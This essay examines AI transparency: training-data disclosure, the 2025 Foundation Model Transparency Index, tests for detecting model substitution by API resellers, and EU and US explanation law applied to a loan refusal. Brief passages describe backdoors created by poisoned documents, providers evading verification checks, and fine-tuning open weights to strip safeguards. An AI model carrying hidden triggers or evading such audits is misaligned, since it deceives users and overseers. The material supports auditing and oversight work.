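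Even a full release can have opaque parts, because developers often use other language models to write or select training data. Language models generated most of the mathematics and coding data used in the later training of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Apertus learned partly from model-written answers that another model had helped to score. A developer can publish all this text but may not know much about the model that produced it. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that reading generated text isn't a reliable way to find out what a model learned from it.

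Publishing the training data also does little to expose a backdoor, which is a harmful response that the model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a few poisoned documents can create one. An outsider would have to find those documents among trillions of tokens without knowing the trigger.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have scored major developers on their disclosures since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 indicators covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. One indicator, for example, is whether a company discloses the five main sources of its licensed data. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, which could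 respond to their scores and add information. For six of the 13, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, the team had to gather the information itself.

The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and not much above the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October.

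The fall in the average does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive, because the team replaced or tightened many of the indicators in 2025. The team also scored four companies for the first time, and all four got low scores: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

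Some of the decline is real, however. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it disclosed neither in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to prepare a report, down from 74%.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored nothing on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. OpenAI has published the exact dimensions of gpt-oss, but this didn't count because the index scores each company's flagship model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Scores varied widely among companies that release open weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30.

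### Checking which model is answering

Documentation is of little use to customers if the provider describes one model and serves another. A provider can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, or by running a compressed copy with weights rounded to fewer digits.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways to detect whether a provider has substituted a different model for the one it advertises. Asking the model what it is doesn't work well, because models usually name only their family or developer, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changes the answer. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed copy, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider could also pass benchmark tests by recognising popular questions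 and sending only those to the genuine model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test for models with open weights. The auditor sends 200 requests, runs each reply through their own copy of the advertised model, and adds up the surprisal, −log p, of its tokens. The score of a reply is

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

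Suppose the advertised model's expected total for a given reply is 25, with a standard deviation of 5. A total of 42 gives a z-score of 3.4, which suggests that something else wrote the text. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which can make all their replies more or less surprising. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the z-scores average closest to zero, then counts how many are still above 3.

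Across 26 services that appeared to be honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But when the substitute was the previous version of Qwen, running on its developer's own platform, the test never detected it using requests that imitated ordinary use, even with 400 of them.

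Customers can't apply this test to closed models such as GPT or Claude because they don't have the weights. If they buy access from a reseller, they can check whether it has substituted another model by comparing the reseller's replies with those from the official API. *KBF* (2026) reports a method of this kind that caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

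Customers who use a model through a reseller have good reason to check which model they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and examined three of them more closely. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their style of reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers. According to the paper, a failed test suggests substitution but does not prove it. Studies that relied on such a service may therefore report results for a different model from the one they name.

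Comparison with the official API can't detect cheating by the developer itself, since there is nothing independent to compare the API with. In principle, a developer could send a zero-knowledge proof with each reply to show, without revealing the weights, that it did the right computation, but existing proofs are very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days.

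In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes checking only random samples of the computation. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights, hidden prompts and settings without disclosing them. After each reply, the developer proves that some randomly chosen pieces of the computation agree with the commitment, allowing for rounding. The chance that 20 random pieces all look right is about one in a million if half of all the pieces are wrong, but 12% if only a tenth are, so detecting a smaller share of wrong pieces takes more samples. With Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass.

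Song is an independent researcher working alone, and his tests used fairly small models. A proof would show only that the provider used the model it had committed to, so someone would still have to check that the published safety tests were run on that model.

### What the law makes companies tell

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. The table lists these rules alongside the other main duties in Europe and the United States. GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

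| Rule | Who must tell whom | What they must tell | Does it require a mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical documentation | Developer to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, size, training process, data, computing power, test results | No |
| AI Act, documentation for customers | Developer to companies that build on the model | Abilities, limits, technical requirements | No |
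| AI Act, training summary | Developer to the public | Main sources of training data | No |
| GDPR, automated decisions | Whoever is responsible for the decision to the person affected | Procedure and principles actually applied to her data | In plain terms |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to a refused applicant | Main reasons for the refusal | No, only reasons |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models to the public and the state | Safety plans, model reports, serious incidents | No |
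| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI to the public | Summary of training data | No |

The technical documentation required by the AI Act comes closest to describing how a model works, since it must include the main design choices and what the developer meant the model to optimise. But OpenAI could provide all of that for gpt-oss without knowing what any of the model's neurons does. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence don't have to prepare the first two documents in the table, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They still have to publish the training summary.

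The summary follows a template from the European Commission. Among other things, a developer has to name the web domains from which it collected the most text, but not the individual pages or books. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for these summaries in March 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They reviewed five from other developers. Four met the Act's standard, including those for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model did not. Since small teams met the standard, the work involved is a poor excuse for the large companies that didn't.

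These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model through an API or with access to the source code, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary for an older model isn't yet a breach.

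The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, which include judging whether a person is creditworthy. The company that supplies such a system must make it "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A person harmed by the decision can ask the deployer, here the lender, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rules would come closer to requiring a mechanism, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation covers only systems on the high-risk list, so it will probably have little effect until those duties apply.

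### A €10 phone contract

For now, the strongest right to an explanation in the EU comes from the GDPR. If a company makes certain decisions about a person automatically, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then declined to tell her how it had used her data, citing trade secrets.

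The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't use either to understand and contest the decision. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

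In Creel's terms, the Court asked for something like functional transparency and said that structural or run transparency could not replace it. The lender with the three-weight formula could comply in one sentence: "Without the missed payment, we would have put your chance of repaying at 62% instead of 33%." Publishing a complete record of a language model's activations would not meet the requirement.

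### A loan refused with a language model's help

Suppose the lender instead has a language model read her bank statements and her letter, and the model recommends a refusal.

The right to an explanation of the logic applies to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect the person. It may still apply when a loan officer signs the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The right probably still applies if the officer approves every recommendation with one click, but probably not if the officer reads the files and often overrules the model.

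The lender has to provide the explanation, even if it rents the model from OpenAI or Anthropic. It can't simply refer the question to the developer, because the developer doesn't know how the model reached its recommendation either. The lender can easily ask the model for its reasons, but the reasons it states may not be the actual ones.

A better method is to change the application and run the model again. If the model recommended refusal in 85 of 100 runs with the missed payment and in 20 of 100 without it, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that the missed payment had probably decided the outcome. The Court suggested giving this kind of information. It is less clear whether this information describes the principles the lender "actually applied", since it shows how the model behaves and not how it works. The case didn't involve a language model, so the Court left this question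 open.

The test also covers only the changes someone thought to try. If the applicant's postcode affected the decision as much as the missed payment did, a lender that varied only her payment history would give her a true explanation that hid possible discrimination.

The lender could avoid much of this difficulty by using the model only to extract the applicant's years in her job and number of missed payments from the documents, then applying the readable formula to make the decision. The lender could then state its rule exactly. If the model had misread 60 months as 60 years, the applicant could see the wrong number and have it corrected. But she would lose the chance that something else in her letter might lead the model to approve the loan.

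### American law

The United States has no general right to an explanation of this kind. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific main reasons, at least on request. These must be faithful to the actual decision, whether a loan officer or a neural network made it. But a short list of reasons such as "missed payments" is enough, and the lender doesn't have to say how the model weighed them.

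State laws on AI mostly require developers to publish or file documents. Under California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, developers of generative AI must publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. SB 53, also in force since then, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest companies must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

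Two other state rules more closely resemble the European ones. From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will let consumers ask businesses about the logic of automated technology used for significant decisions, including lending. However, the state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, which may exclude many loan applications. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would require companies to give the main reasons for an adverse decision and say how far an AI system contributed to it, but legislators postponed its February 2026 start.

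### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies give several reasons for disclosing less. Competitors might copy a model that took years to develop. Loan applicants might use what they know about the model to get loans they shouldn't have. And a neural network may be too complicated to explain at all.

All three claims can be true, but they can also benefit whoever makes them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat a lender or an employer as an agent that acts partly on the public's behalf but has its own interests. Such an agent can use secrecy to hide bias or its choice of a cheap, inaccurate system. They therefore argue that courts and regulators shouldn't accept these claims without scrutiny. They also think people overstate technical opacity, because a company can disclose a good deal about even the least understandable model. For example,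 even if nobody can explain a lender's neural network, the lender can still publish what data the network receives and how often the network is wrong.

Gaming also covers fewer cases than companies suggest. Cofone and Strandburg don't count it as gaming when a person learns which factors matter and honestly improves her case. A loan applicant who starts paying her bills on time because the lender considers missed payments has become a better risk. A bank's payment records are difficult to fake, even for someone who knows the formula. Gaming is a more serious concern when a language model reads applicants' letters, because applicants who knew its exact instructions could fill their letters with phrases it responds to.

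Their proposal starts with disclosing a system's error rates for different groups of people, which reveals little about the system itself. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20% of the reliable borrowers in one district and 5% of those elsewhere. It would then have to justify the difference or disclose more. The idea is sensible, but a lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't count wrongful refusals directly. It would have to estimate them, perhaps by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model had rejected.

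### Privacy and misuse

Training data can contain personal information, and publishing the data makes that information easy to find. Publication also gives copyright holders evidence for lawsuits, and Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less data. Privacy is a good reason for caution, and a much stronger one than a company's wish to avoid being sued, since the people suing may be in the right.

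The best argument against openness is that people can misuse the weights. Anyone who has them can cheaply fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too. Open data can also show attackers which languages are rare in the safety training, and harmful requests in those languages succeed more often. But researchers learned much of what they know about the weaknesses of language models from open ones. Zingg and colleagues think that attackers currently gain more from openness, because developers have no quick and reliable way to fix a model after someone finds a flaw.

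This argument applies to weights and, to some extent, to data. It doesn't justify a company withholding a training summary or the size of its model, and it certainly doesn't justify refusing to tell an applicant why she didn't get a loan.

### Disclosure to regulators only

A company can also disclose information to some people and not others. Cofone and Strandburg point out that applicants, competitors and the general public want different things from a disclosure, so the law can treat them differently. In the EU, the AI Office can already read technical documentation that the public can't, and a court can examine a trade secret before deciding what an applicant may see.

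Giving regulators confidential access addresses most of the objection about trade secrets and much of the one about misuse. But the public then has to trust the regulator, and fewer people look for mistakes. Zingg and colleagues add that auditors with confidential access face the same technical limits as everybody else. They can't confirm how the company trained the weights or predict from the weights everything the model will do.

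### When disclosure achieves too little

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten limits to using transparency to hold the owners of algorithms to account. For example, a company can hide the important facts in a mass of documents, and people can see inside a system without understanding it. Disclosures also go out of date. A model card from March 2026 couldn't have included the instruction to keep replies short that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April.

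Ananny and Crawford's most important point is that disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it, and changes nothing if the company has the power to ignore them. They want people to examine the whole arrangement of companies, users and software, not only the inside of the algorithm. The ruling in C-203/22 partly meets their criticism of disclosure, because it ties the explanation to a right to contest the decision.

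Recent evidence suggests that disclosure also suits some people much better than others. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy how well current transparency practices reflected their needs. Among the builders, 53% answered "very well", compared with 49% of the policymakers and 28% of the users. The researchers recruited many of the policymakers through their own contacts, so that group may not be typical. All three groups wanted much the same from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy. However, the gap between the features people considered important and those they could find was much larger for users than for builders.
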